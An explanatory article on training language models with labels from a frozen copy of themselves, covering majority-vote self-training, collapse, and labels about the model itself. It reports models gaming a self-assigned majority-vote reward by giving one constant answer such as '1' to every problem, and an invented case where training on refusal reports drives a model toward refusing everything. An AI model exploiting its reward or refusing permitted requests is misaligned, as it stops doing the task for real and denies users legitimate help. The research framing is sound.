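# Training a language model on labels from a frozen copy of itself

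## The two copies and the labels that pass between them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training usually needs a label for each input, such as a correct answer, a rating or a worked solution, and people supply these slowly or not at all. The model can produce the labels instead. The developer copies the weights before training begins, uses one fixed copy (the frozen labeller) to label a pool of inputs, and trains the other copy (the learner) on those labels. Most research papers call the frozen labeller the teacher and the learner the student.

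The idea is old, but its use on language models has grown fast. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) counts more than two hundred works in one branch of the field up to August 2026.

### One training step

θ₀ denotes the weights before training, and θₜ denotes the learner's weights after t updates. The two copies are identical at t = 0.

1. Take an input x from the pool.
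2. Run the frozen labeller, with weights θ₀, on x and record its label. The labeller's input may include material that the learner will not get.
3. Run the learner, with weights θₜ, on x and compute the loss L, a number that measures how far the learner's output lies from the label.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which a small change would alter L.
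5. Move the learner's weights a little way against the gradient: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ), where η is the learning rate. Leave θ₀ alone.

Some developers label the whole pool once and store the labels, after which they no longer need the frozen labeller. Others have to run it throughout training because the labels are comments on text that the learner has just written.

If the label is a single answer, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to that answer. If the label is a whole distribution over next tokens, the developer needs a measure of distance between distributions, and the common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

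KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and the labeller gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 while the learner gives 0.6 and 0.4. With the labeller first, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4), about 0.23. With the learner first it is about 0.31, so the order matters. Papers call the labeller-first version forward KL and the learner-first version reverse KL. Forward KL pushes the learner to give probability to every token that is likely under the labeller, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on one of them. The Jensen–Shannon divergence instead compares each distribution with the average of the two, and in its usual form it is symmetric.

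A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat the label as a constant when computing the gradient. Its purpose is clearest when the labeller isn't frozen. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) uses the current model as both learner and labeller, and gives it an error message when it acts as labeller. Gradient descent could then reduce the loss by moving the learner's output towards the label, or by changing the shared weights until the error message no longer affected the label and the label matched the learner's output, which would ruin the label. The stop-gradient prevents the second. A frozen labeller doesn't need a stop-gradient because training doesn't change θ₀.

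A stop-gradient treats the label as a constant within one training step, but it does not freeze the labeller. A live labeller, which is the learner itself in its current state, has new weights at the next step and may label the same input differently.

### Four kinds of label

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample prompt to find the derivative of f(x) = 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2, which is 14. The same problem can illustrate four kinds of label that a frozen labeller might provide. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

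For a *majority-vote answer*, the labeller solves the problem 32 times. Twenty-one solutions end in 14, six end in 11 (the value of f itself, from skipping the differentiation), and the other five give various other answers, so the label is 14.

The label can be a preference or a score. The labeller reads two finished solutions, one ending in 14 and one in 11, and either picks the first as better or scores each out of ten. The learner trains towards the preferred or higher-scoring solution.

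A label can be *a next-token distribution computed with extra context*. Suppose the labeller has the problem and a worked solution, while the learner has only the problem. After the learner writes "f′(x) =", the labeller assigns a probability of 0.9 to the token "6" and 0.1 to "3", and the learner assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The labeller's distribution is the label for that position, and every position in the learner's text has its own label.

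A label can be a statement about the model itself. For example, the labeller got the problem right in 21 of 32 attempts, so the label is "this model usually answers this question correctly". The learner trains to give that reply when asked whether it could solve the problem.

The first three labels are about the problem, and 14 remains the right answer however the learner's weights change. The fourth is self-referential. It is true of the frozen copy, θ₀, but training can make it false of the learner, θₜ.

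### How a model can learn from its equal

At the start of training the labeller knows exactly what the learner knows, and it is fair to ask what there is to teach. In the plainest case there is nothing. Let both copies read the same text, and let the label be the labeller's next-token distribution. A network turns raw scores, one for each token, into probabilities, and for forward KL the slope of the loss with respect to the learner's score for token v is

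∂L/∂zᵥ = p_learner(v) − p_labeller(v)

as Robert and Qader set out (up to a constant factor). In the two-token example above the slopes are −0.3 for "6" and +0.3 for "3", so the update raises the first score and lowers the second. But identical weights reading identical text give identical probabilities. Every slope is zero, hence θ₁ = θ₀, and the same holds at the next step and at every step after it. Reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence are also flat at that point.

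Replacing the distribution with single answers sampled from the labeller does not help. The gradient is then zero on average, so the updates vary randomly and don't move the learner in any consistent direction. Always using the labeller's most probable answer does give a consistent direction, because it makes the learner's most probable answer even more probable, but it adds no new evidence about whether that answer is right.

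The labeller needs some advantage over the copy being trained. In practice, this comes from pooling many samples, from extra context, or because judging an answer can be easier than producing one.

Pooling answers works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If a model reaches the right answer in 40% of its attempts and spreads the other 60% over many wrong ones, the most common answer among 32 attempts will almost always be right. But if half of all attempts share one mistake, that mistake will usually win the vote. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, tested how much of the benefit of pooling a model can learn. They had a four-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt 83 problems from the AMC 2023 mathematics competition 32 times each, without using the answer key, and compared several ways of turning the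 votes into a training signal.

| What the learner trained on | Accuracy on the 83 problems (%) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 66.0 | 0 |
| Solutions that agree with the vote, as text to imitate | 66.5 | 1.4 |
| Preference pairs built from the vote | 66.4 | 1.0 |
| A reward for agreeing with the vote | 70.3 | 8.1 |
| Next-token distributions from a frozen copy that reads one agreeing solution | 76.5 | 1.2 |
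| The same, with a solution checked against the true answer | 76.9 | 1.2 |

The preference method was at a disadvantage because its filter left only 12 pairs to train on. Even so, the form of the label clearly matters a great deal. Training the model to imitate solutions that reached the majority answer barely changed its results. The larger gain came when the frozen copy took one such solution as extra context and labeled every token of all 32 attempts, including the wrong ones. The learner was tested on the same 83 problems it trained on, so some of the gain could be adaptation to those questions. But it also improved on material it had never trained on, from 32.5% to 39.5% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 43.9% to 48.9% on graduate-level science questions. The gains were largest where the majority answer was right but only narrowly ahead, and scores fell where the model was confidently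 wrong.

The labeller's most direct advantage is extra context. Robert and Qader describe the labeller as no stronger than the learner but better informed. The information can be a worked solution, as in the calculus example, or a document, as in *GATES* (2026), where the labelling role reads a source text and the learner must answer without it (both roles there use the live weights, with no frozen copy). It can also be a user's complaint. Hübotter and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, the model writes one that includes n, and the user replies, "Don't include n". When the model rereads its answer with that feedback but no corrected program, the probabilities it assigns to a few tokens around the mistake fall, and the others hardly change.

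Zhao and colleagues point out that if a problem is too hard for the model to understand, the labeller cannot give useful guidance even with the true solution in its context.

For some tasks, judging an answer can be easier than producing one. Confirming that 97 × 89 = 8,633 takes one multiplication, while finding the two factors takes a search. Whether this holds for a given language model on a given task has to be tested, and the evidence here is thinner. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that evaluation is often easier than generation, and they hypothesize that explaining a given solution is easier than finding one. Their results are consistent with this hypothesis but do not test it separately, because their labeller always has the solution as well.

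The list of three has an exception. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) studies simple statistical models and finds that a student fitted only to its teacher's predictions on fresh inputs, with no true labels, can outperform the teacher. This shows that a student can sometimes improve on an equal through statistics alone. The result is consistent with the zero-gradient argument, which applies to a learner that starts at the labeller's own weights, because the regression student is fitted anew.

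The labeller is not independent of the learner. *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (2026) notes that the two share parameters, architecture and often errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

### Three practices that look similar

In ordinary distillation, a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one. The loss may be identical to the one used when a model trains on labels from a frozen copy of itself, but the larger model has abilities the small one lacks, so the gap between them exists without any extra context or voting. Somebody must already have trained the larger model, and it must run alongside the learner if it is to score the learner's own text.

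A reward model also produces labels, in the form of scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators rank a model's answers, and developers train the reward model, a separate network, to predict the rankings. Its scores carry information from outside the original model about what the annotators preferred, whereas a frozen labeller's scores are based only on what was in θ₀ and any context the developer supplies.

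The closest lookalike is the penalty for moving away from a reference model. Many reinforcement-learning recipes keep a fixed copy of the starting model and add to the loss a KL term that grows as the learner departs from it. Here too there is a frozen copy and a KL divergence, but both copies read the same input. That is the case computed above, in which the gradient at the start is zero. Such a penalty can hold a learner back while another signal pushes it; by itself it teaches nothing. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*, use both devices in one loss:

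L = L_reward + β L_label + α L_reference

The middle term provides the labels by comparing the learner with the current model reading extra context. The last term compares the learner with a fixed reference model, which keeps it from drifting. Setting α to zero removes the last term, and setting β to zero removes the middle one. A frozen labeller with extra context partly serves both purposes, because a learner that imitates θ₀ will stay close to it, even when θ₀ has extra context.

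### Ancestry

Training a model on its own output, known as self-training, goes back at least to the 1990s. *Cross-domain Chinese Sentence Pattern Parsing* (2024) cites work by Yarowsky from 1995 as an early example. The basic method, as described in *Cross-Task Knowledge-Constrained Self Training* (2009), is to fit a model to a small labelled set, run it on a large unlabelled one, assume that its predictions are correct, and retrain on them. The same paper notes that the method was popular but had little theoretical support. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual safeguard, which is to accept only predictions above a confidence threshold and to keep the human labels in the training data. *Pseudo-Label*, by Lee, uses a simpler variant for deep networks, treating the class with the highest predicted probability as the true label and training on these labels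 alongside the real ones. Lee showed that this in effect rewards the network for being certain, and it relies on the assumption that the boundaries between classes run through regions where data are sparse.

The practice of keeping a second copy that changes more slowly arose separately. Deep Q-learning, which taught neural networks to play Atari games, trains a network to predict future score, using targets computed partly from the network's own predictions. Its 2015 version computes those targets with a separate copy, the target network, which takes on the current weights at set intervals and stays fixed in between. In *Mean teachers are better role models*, Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) applied a more gradual version to image classification. Their teacher's weights θ′ follow the student's by θ′ₜ = αθ′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)θₜ. With α = 0.999, the value for most of training, the teacher moves a thousandth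 of the way toward the student at each step. The student learns from a few human labels and from the teacher's predictions on differently distorted versions of the same images. With 250 labelled photographs of house numbers and about 73,000 unlabelled ones, the error rate was 4.35%, against 27.77% for training on the labels alone. Tarvainen and Valpola also warned that in all such methods the targets a model makes for itself may be wrong, and that a student that gives them too much weight stops learning anything new, which they call confirmation bias.

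### On-policy self-distillation

The method of Zhao and colleagues combines most of these pieces. "On-policy" means that the learner trains on text it has written itself, so it gets guidance in the situations its own mistakes lead to, which training on someone else's polished solutions does not offer. Zhao and colleagues train Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters using up to 30,000 mathematics problems, each with a worked solution y*.

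The learner receives a problem x and writes an attempt ŷ, which the method cuts off at 1,024 tokens. The frozen labeller then receives x, the solution y*, and an instruction to understand the solution and solve the problem in its own way. It never writes that new solution. Instead the software feeds it the learner's attempt, and in a single pass it computes, at every position n, what it would have considered likely next. The learner's own distributions at the same positions are already within reach, so the loss is an average over the attempt:

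L(θₜ) = (1/|ŷ|) Σₙ KL( p_θ₀(· | x, y*, ŷ_<n) ‖ p_θₜ(· | x, ŷ_<n) )

Here |ŷ| is the length of the attempt and ŷ_<n is the part of it before position n. Both copies receive the same prefix, but only the frozen copy also receives y*, and after the first update their weights differ too. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, one attempt yields two tables of roughly 1,024 by 150,000 probabilities. This is a much richer signal than the single right-or-wrong mark that a whole solution gets in reinforcement learning.

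Much of that signal concerned style. In the configuration that Zhao and colleagues adopted, the mean divergence for the smallest model was 0.85 on style words, such as "wait", "maybe" and "so", and 0.14 on mathematical terms. Without a correction, the loss would have trained the learner mostly to imitate the labeller's style. They therefore cap how much any one vocabulary entry can contribute to the loss at any position. In a test on the smallest model, the cap kept accuracy from falling during training.

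After 100 steps, the average score over three competitions rose from 37.1% to 42.5% for the smallest model, from 61.2% to 61.4% for the middle one and from 61.8% to 63.4% for the largest. GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of solutions and rewards the correct ones, reached 37.7%, 62.7% and 64.0% at its best checkpoints. Zhao and colleagues' own method scores highest at every size when they also use its best checkpoints, but picking the best of several noisy scores inflates any method's results. Only the smallest model's gain is large enough to be much evidence of improvement. Robert and Qader warn that competitions of this kind have about thirty questions, and that even a random training signal can raise scores on Qwen models.

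Training the models simply to imitate the same worked solutions lowered the average at all three sizes, to 35.8% for the smallest model. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the solutions' terse style. When a labeller was given the solutions as extra context instead, they helped or, at worst, made no difference.

GRPO wrote eight solutions of up to 16,000 tokens for each problem, while on-policy self-distillation wrote one short attempt. But Robert and Qader cite a measurement at equal budgets in which a step of self-distillation took 20.6 seconds and a step of GRPO took 11.2, so self-distillation saves time only by needing fewer steps. Training also can't continue indefinitely, because Zhao and colleagues report that performance can collapse after more than 100 steps.

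Their paper is oddly brief about the choice of labeller. The method section defines both roles with the same weights θ, which reads like a live labeller with a stop-gradient. The group mentions only in the experimental details that they fixed the labeller at the initial model. They explain in one sentence that this helped to stabilise training and kept the learner from moving too far from its starting point.

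## Why a fixed labeller steadies learning

Zhao and colleagues gave stability as a reason for fixing their labeller. The argument behind that reason has four premises:

1. A live labeller changes with every update of the learner.
2. Those changes alter the labels that the learner trains on next.
3. Some outputs satisfy the labeller without being right.
4. Fixing the labeller cuts this feedback.

A stop-gradient doesn't cut the feedback, because each update still changes the next labels as a side effect.

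The same instability had already appeared in deep Q-learning. Successive game screens look alike, so an update that raises the network's prediction for one screen usually raises its prediction for the next. The target depends on that next prediction, so it rises too, and predictions can then oscillate or diverge. Deep Q-learning uses a target network to prevent this. Researchers working on text classification described the problem again in 2021, noting that when teacher and student update in turn, a small change in the teacher can cause a large one in the student. They let the labels keep changing but computed the student's gradient to account for how the labels would respond.

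Live majority voting is more exposed than Q-learning in that its labels come entirely from the model, while every Q-learning target includes points from the actual game.

### A constant answer that earns full reward

Suppose a learner always answers "0" to all ten questions in a set. A live labeller samples the learner 32 times per question and uses the majority answer as the label. Every sample is "0", so every label is "0" and the learner gets full reward on all ten questions. If the labels were instead set by the frozen labeller's majority answers before training began, and only one of them is "0", the learner gets reward on only that question, which is one tenth of the total.

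| Learner | Mean reward from live votes | Mean reward from stored labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the stored label in 70% of samples on each question | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Always gives the stored label | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always answers "0" | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The maximum reward is 1.0, so the constant answer is one optimum under live votes, though it is a poor policy under stored labels. Any learner that gives a question the same final answer every time earns full reward from live votes, whether its answers are all right, all wrong or all "0". The third premise therefore follows from how the reward is calculated when labels come from live majority votes. Whether training actually ends at the constant answer has to be tested by experiment.

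Stored labels would not correct a learner that already answers "0" every time. Reinforcement-learning methods of this kind usually score each sample by its reward minus the average for its group. If all 32 samples end in "0" and the stored label is 14, every reward equals the average of zero, so the gradient is zero. Stored labels help earlier, while a few samples still end in 14, because those samples then get a positive score, whereas a live vote for "0" would give them a negative one.

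### Collapse under live votes

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, on labels it produced by majority vote during training. At each step the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and the most common final answer to each problem became its label. A solution earned 1 if it matched the label and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty (weighted 0.001) for moving away from the base model. The three training sets were DAPO, with 17,398 competition problems; MATH, with 12,000 generally easier ones; and 919 problems from the AIME competitions of 1983 to 2023. They tested the trained models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC problems that were not in the training data.

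At its best, the model trained on live votes had roughly twice the accuracy of the base model, whichever training set it used. On MATH and AIME it matched a model rewarded with true answers. On DAPO it kept pace with that model at first, peaked at about 400 to 600 steps, and then declined while the other went on improving. As accuracy fell, the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the base model both jumped. By step 1,200 the learner was answering every problem with some incoherent text and a boxed 1. Asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then 1. (There are eight.)

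A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, and the seven-billion-parameter model collapsed on MATH when trained for more than two passes over the data.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) measures the same outcome in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Over the last 50 steps, the share of samples with 1 as their final answer approached 100%. Training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. About 2.4% of the problems have 1 as their true answer, so the learner was right only on those. With stored labels that were all correct, always answering 1 would have been rewarded only on those same problems.

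Training on live votes doesn't always end in collapse. Shafayat and colleagues saw none in ten passes over the 919 AIME problems, but at 16 problems per step that is only about 575 steps, close to where the DAPO run peaked. Their result on the easiest third of DAPO is better evidence. Three passes over it take nearly 1,090 steps, by which point the learner trained on the full set had broken down. On the easy third, held-out accuracy did not drop, and the self-assigned reward quickly settled at around 0.9, so the learner could gain little more by becoming consistent. They also trained directly on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. For nearly every problem, the learner came to give the same response each time, yet accuracy remained high. The gradient from the votes vanishes once all samples for a problem agree, and this probably happened before training could push the learner toward one answer for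 all the problems.

### How one question's label affects another's

A live labeller's weights change at every training step, but a majority-vote label changes only when another answer overtakes the leader. If 21 of 32 samples give the answer 14 and six give 11, a small update will leave the label at 14. Labels that are scores or whole distributions can change with even a small update.

But majority labels do flip over a long run. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as it trained on live votes over 500 MATH problems. On problems that went from right to wrong during training or stayed wrong throughout, the correct answer received nearly 58% of the votes at the start and almost none by the final third of training. Problems that went wrong rarely recovered. Some of the measured decline comes from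 selecting problems by how they ended, but the drop is large, and labels stored at the start would have preserved many of the early correct votes.

Early in training on DAPO, the feedback in the second premise must have spread between problems through the weights they share. One pass over the set takes about 1,090 steps, so at the peak the learner had trained on no more than 9,600 of the 17,398 problems. If a pass visits each problem once, none of them had yet received a second label, so a wrong vote could not yet have caused another wrong vote on the same problem by making the wrong answer likelier.

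Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how strong this sharing is. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem came from training on that problem, and the rest came from training on the others. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem, and many wrong labels do damage only if they push the weights in a common direction. The errors in their models had no common direction. At every checkpoint they examined, the expected update from live votes pointed the same way as the update from true answers. Feedback from a live labeller is therefore harmful only when errors line up across problems, as they do when a learner starts giving 1 as the answer to everything.

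Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a theory of how errors come to line up. Take a problem with two possible answers, A and B, and let p be the probability that the learner gives A. When three samples vote, the average push on the raw score for A, relative to B, is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

At p = 0.6 this is +0.048, and at p = 0.4 it is −0.048. Training therefore raises the probability of whichever answer is already more likely, and the update changes sign at p = 0.5.

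Under the same training rule, a stored label gives a push of p(1 − p) if the label is A and −p(1 − p) if it is B, so the sign of the push never depends on the learner. Suppose the stored label is A, and updates on other problems have lowered p from 0.6 to 0.45. The stored label pushes p back up with a strength of about 0.25, whereas the live vote would push it further down with a strength of about 0.025.

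Ding then connects N problems through one shared parameter, which might represent a bias towards a particular number. If half of the problems lean to A and half to B, their pushes on the shared parameter cancel. But suppose that chance moves it slightly towards A. The problems leaning to A become more confident, those leaning to B less so, and as long as most are undecided (with p between about 0.21 and 0.79), the imbalance adds to the shift. The shift grows exponentially, which would explain why collapse looks sudden. It stops growing once the problems have become confident, but each problem's own parameters receive only 1/N of the training signal, so with more problems this takes longer. Above a critical number of problems, all of them end with the same answer:

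N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F₀])

δ is the size of the initial shift, λ measures how strongly each problem depends on the shared parameter, F₀ is the strength of the push at the start, and F* is its greatest possible strength, about 0.096. With invented values of δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the critical number is about 660 if each problem's favoured answer starts at probability 0.6 and about 3,400 if it starts at 0.7, so a more confident model can train on more problems before it collapses.

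With stored labels, the same toy model gives the opposite result, provided that it starts out giving each problem's label a probability above one half. A shift towards A moves p closer to one half on the B-labelled problems, where p(1 − p) is largest, so their push towards B grows. The model becomes more certain on the A-labelled problems, so their push towards A shrinks. The net effect opposes the shift, which dies away. This is the most exact form of the stability argument, but it applies to a toy model with only two answers and one shared parameter.

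Evidence from networks supports the mechanism more than the formula. When Ding trained a small Transformer (the type of network behind language models) on its own votes, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse. But predictions made from the network's initial state were right no more often than predicting collapse every time would have been. Ding reports that *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found training stable on 128 problems or fewer, while sets of 512 or more consistently led models to exploit the reward. This fits the theory's claim about the number of problems. The 919 AIME problems that did not cause collapse appear to be an exception, unless those runs were too short.

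### Labels stored before training

Shafayat and colleagues tested the fourth premise directly. They had the base model vote on the training problems, stored the results, and used them as labels for reinforcement learning. Training was far steadier than with live votes, and accuracy was comparable to what live votes had achieved. The live-vote runs had also used the base model, but only as the reference for a penalty on departing from it. At a weight of 0.001, that penalty had not prevented collapse, although a heavier one might have done better.

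This is one comparison on one base model. *RoiRL* (2025) reports a similar result on small models, where training in offline rounds was more stable and more accurate than voting and updating continuously. It replaced the reinforcement-learning method as well as changing when the votes were taken, so its gains can't be attributed to steadier labels alone.

The two versions of the paper by Shafayat and colleagues differ on how much is lost by keeping the labeller fixed. Version 1, from May 2025, reported little gain from updating the labels during training and suggested that updating them could add instability. Version 2, from October 2025, reports that updated labels bring gains over a fixed teacher, but it still finds collapse under prolonged training. These findings are compatible if an updated labeller is better for a while and then much worse, in which case the ranking depends on when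 training stops.

There is good reason to expect live votes to have an early advantage, because they can improve as the learner does, whereas if a stored label is wrong, a right answer gets no reward throughout training. Wilson and colleagues found that on problems outside the training set where the majority was initially wrong, a right majority emerged about three times as often as fresh sampling alone would produce. They also cite an earlier experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on its own live votes and the accuracy of its majority answer on 500 MATH problems rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. Labels stored before that training would have stayed at the lower accuracy. A fixed labeller prevents labels from improving as well as from getting worse, and moving-average and periodically refreshed labellers are attempts to allow some of the improvement.

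### Where the argument stops

A model can learn stably and still learn wrong answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that trained on AIME 2025, where its majority votes were almost all wrong from the start. Its samples came to agree almost completely while its accuracy fell to zero. Keeping the first votes as fixed labels would not have helped, because they were already wrong.

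The fourth premise holds fully only for stored labels. When a frozen labeller comments on text the learner has just written, the labeller's weights are fixed but its input still depends on the learner. Training can move the learner towards text that the labeller judges inaccurately, which is how a learner can exploit a frozen scorer. The on-policy method of Zhao and colleagues, in which a fixed labeller reads each new attempt, could still collapse after more than 100 steps.

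*Don't Peek at the Answer* also weakens the feedback, but without fixing the labeller. It keeps live votes and blocks the gradient on the tokens that state the final answer, so the reward cannot directly make a popular answer more popular. Accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained on true answers. Shafayat and colleagues also tried stopping training early, using 1% of DAPO, set aside with its true answers, to choose the stopping point. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out set, so this small sample was enough to choose a checkpoint close to the best.

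## Labels about the model itself, and how they go out of date

A label about the model itself can become wrong as the model changes, unlike the label 14 in the calculus example. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a small random-number function whose parameters are named max and min. In 26 of 30 samples, the model said that a call with 10 and 2 returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. After they renamed the parameters a and b, it made the mistake in only one of 30 samples. They turn experiments like this into training questions, here roughly "If the parameters had neutral names, would your description of the range change?", with the label "yes". This label describes Gemma-3-27B as it was when tested, and further training could make it false.

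### What the label depends on

An ordinary label depends only on the input, y = f(x). A self-referential label also depends on the model's weights θ, so it can change even when the input stays the same. It has the form y = s(x, θ), where s is a fixed procedure for examining the model on input x. In the Gemma example, s samples the model 30 times on each version of the prompt and compares how often the mistake occurs. The frozen labeller supplies s(x, θ₀), but the correct label for the learner after t updates is s(x, θₜ).

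The choice of s also determines how easily a label becomes false. In the data of Karvonen and colleagues, each claim says that an edit changes the rate of some behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They keep a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. The rate of the Gemma mistake changed by 83 points, so training would have to alter the model a lot before "yes" became wrong. A label decided by 16 samples to 14 could become false after a tiny update.

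Labels for "do I know this?" depend on both the world and the model's weights. The labeling procedure compares the model's answer, which can change, with the true answer, which doesn't. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) traces work on this kind of self-prediction to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), among others. In this work, a model predicts whether it will answer a factual question correctly before giving any answer. It succeeds if its predictions are calibrated, so that, for example, it correctly answers about 80% of the questions to which it assigns an 80% chance. Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether models predict their own knowledge better than other models can, and found mixed but generally positive results at the level of GPT-3.

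Labels about the model itself go out of date fastest when ordinary training improves the model. When Gkountouras and colleagues trained a model on labels built from its own votes, its accuracy rose by as much as 10.5 points. Estimates of its success rate stored before that training would have been too low by the same amount on average.

Some labels describe a model's internals instead of its behaviour. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what information their internal features encode, how their activations affect one another and which input tokens influence the output, using existing interpretability methods as ground truth. Because two networks can produce the same outputs through different internal computations, a label about a feature can go out of date even if none of the model's answers change.

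### Labeller drift and label staleness

Labeller drift occurs when the label for an input changes because the labeller's weights have changed. Label staleness occurs when the label stays the same but the learner changes and no longer matches it.

| | Label about the problem | Label about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen labeller | Label and truth both stay fixed | Label stays fixed, truth can move |
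| Live labeller | Label can move, truth stays fixed | Label and truth can move together |

Freezing the copy that produces the labels stops them from drifting. This doesn't make labels about the problem any less accurate, though their original errors remain. Labels about the model, however, go out of date because the model changes during training and the labels don't. The bottom right cell holds only if the developer obtains each new label by running the current model and recording what it does. If the developer just asks the model what it would do, the live labels will contain whatever mistakes the model makes about itself.

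"Self-referential label drift" is a descriptive phrase for this problem and not an established term. It also blurs the distinction in the table.

Suppose the frozen copy correctly labels 1,000 yes/no questions about its own behaviour, and training then changes the learner's behaviour on 60 of them. If the learner reproduces every label, it gets a perfect score against the stored labels, but only 940 of its answers are correct about its current behaviour. Testing against the stored labels can't reveal the other 60, so the developer has to run the learner on the underlying prompts again to find them.

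Suppose the learner reproduces the 940 labels that are still true, and reports its new behaviour on 47 of the changed questions and its old behaviour on the other 13. Its answers about itself are correct on 987 questions but match only 953 stored labels. It describes itself more accurately than the perfect imitator but scores lower against the labels, so a small drop in that score isn't necessarily a bad sign.

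### Labels that change the behaviour they describe

In that example, the 60 changes could have had any cause. A label that itself causes the change is harder to deal with. The weights that produce the words "I would refuse" also help determine whether the model refuses, so training on those words could make refusals more likely in general. The learner might then refuse borderline requests that the frozen copy answered, which would make the "I would comply" labels for those requests false.

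An invented case shows what happens if the developer keeps correcting the labels. The frozen copy refuses 300 of 1,000 requests. Training on labels that report 300 refusals raises the learner's actual refusals to 340, so 40 labels are now false. The developer relabels with the new behaviour and retrains. If θ is the number of refusals that the learner reports, and each extra reported refusal causes half an extra real one, the number of real refusals is

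z(θ) = 340 + 0.5(θ − 300)

Successive rounds give 340, 360 and 370 refusals, approaching 380, where reports and behaviour agree. If each extra reported refusal caused 1.2 real ones, the sequence would be 340, 388, 446 and would keep rising until the model refused everything.

*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, supplies the general theory. It deals with predictors that influence the outcomes they predict. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when the model with parameters θ is in use, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss on a data point z. Repeated retraining chooses

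θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of the average of ℓ(z; θ) for z drawn from D(θₜ)

Each round fits the model to the data that the previous model produced. Parameters that this step leaves unchanged are performatively stable. Training once on labels from a frozen copy amounts to a single round, and relabelling at intervals adds more. The rounds converge to a stable point if

ε < γ/β

The three symbols have these meanings:

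- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If the parameters move by a distance d, the data distribution moves by at most εd. The distance between distributions is the least average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one into the other.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. If a data point or the parameters move by d, the gradient of the loss changes by at most βd.
- γ is the strength of convexity. The loss curves upwards in every direction at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ, so it has one minimum.

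Two sets of parameters a distance d apart produce data that differ by at most εd, so the gradients in the next round differ by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upwards with strength γ, the new minima are at most βεd/γ apart. Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than one exactly when the condition holds. The refusal example fits this if the loss is ½(θ − z)², which makes β and γ both 1. With ε at 0.5, the learner's reports are 80, then 40, then 20 away from 380.

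Perdomo and colleagues point out that a stable model need not have the lowest possible loss on the data it brings about. Stability also doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour is wanted. At 380, for example, the invented model describes itself perfectly but refuses 80 more requests than it did at the start.

Neural networks don't meet Perdomo and colleagues' assumptions. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the network's function. Different sets of weights can therefore be equally good, so the loss can't have a single minimum and no positive γ exists. Sensitivity is also a problem, because an arbitrarily small change in the weights can move behaviour across a threshold and flip a yes/no label. Language-model training also usually stops long before it reaches a minimum. Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated retraining can fail to converge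 if any one of their assumptions is missing, though it may still converge in a particular case.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the framework so that the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. This removes the problem with swapped units, because the network makes the same predictions before and after the swap. To use such a result, a developer would still need to know ε, which here is how strongly a model's behaviour responds to training on descriptions of that behaviour. The language-model experiments below measure how far behaviour moves, but they don't estimate ε.

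### How much of the behaviour changes

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to explain how hints affect its answers. The model sees a multiple-choice question with a line such as "Hint: A" and has to state how its answer would change without the hint. All the labels describe the original model. During training on these explanations alone, the share of questions on which the trained model matched the original both with and without the hint fell to about 54%, mostly within the first 1,000 steps. Almost all of the change was in the answers to hinted questions. Since the model was trained only on descriptions of its behaviour, learning to give those descriptions must have changed the behaviour.

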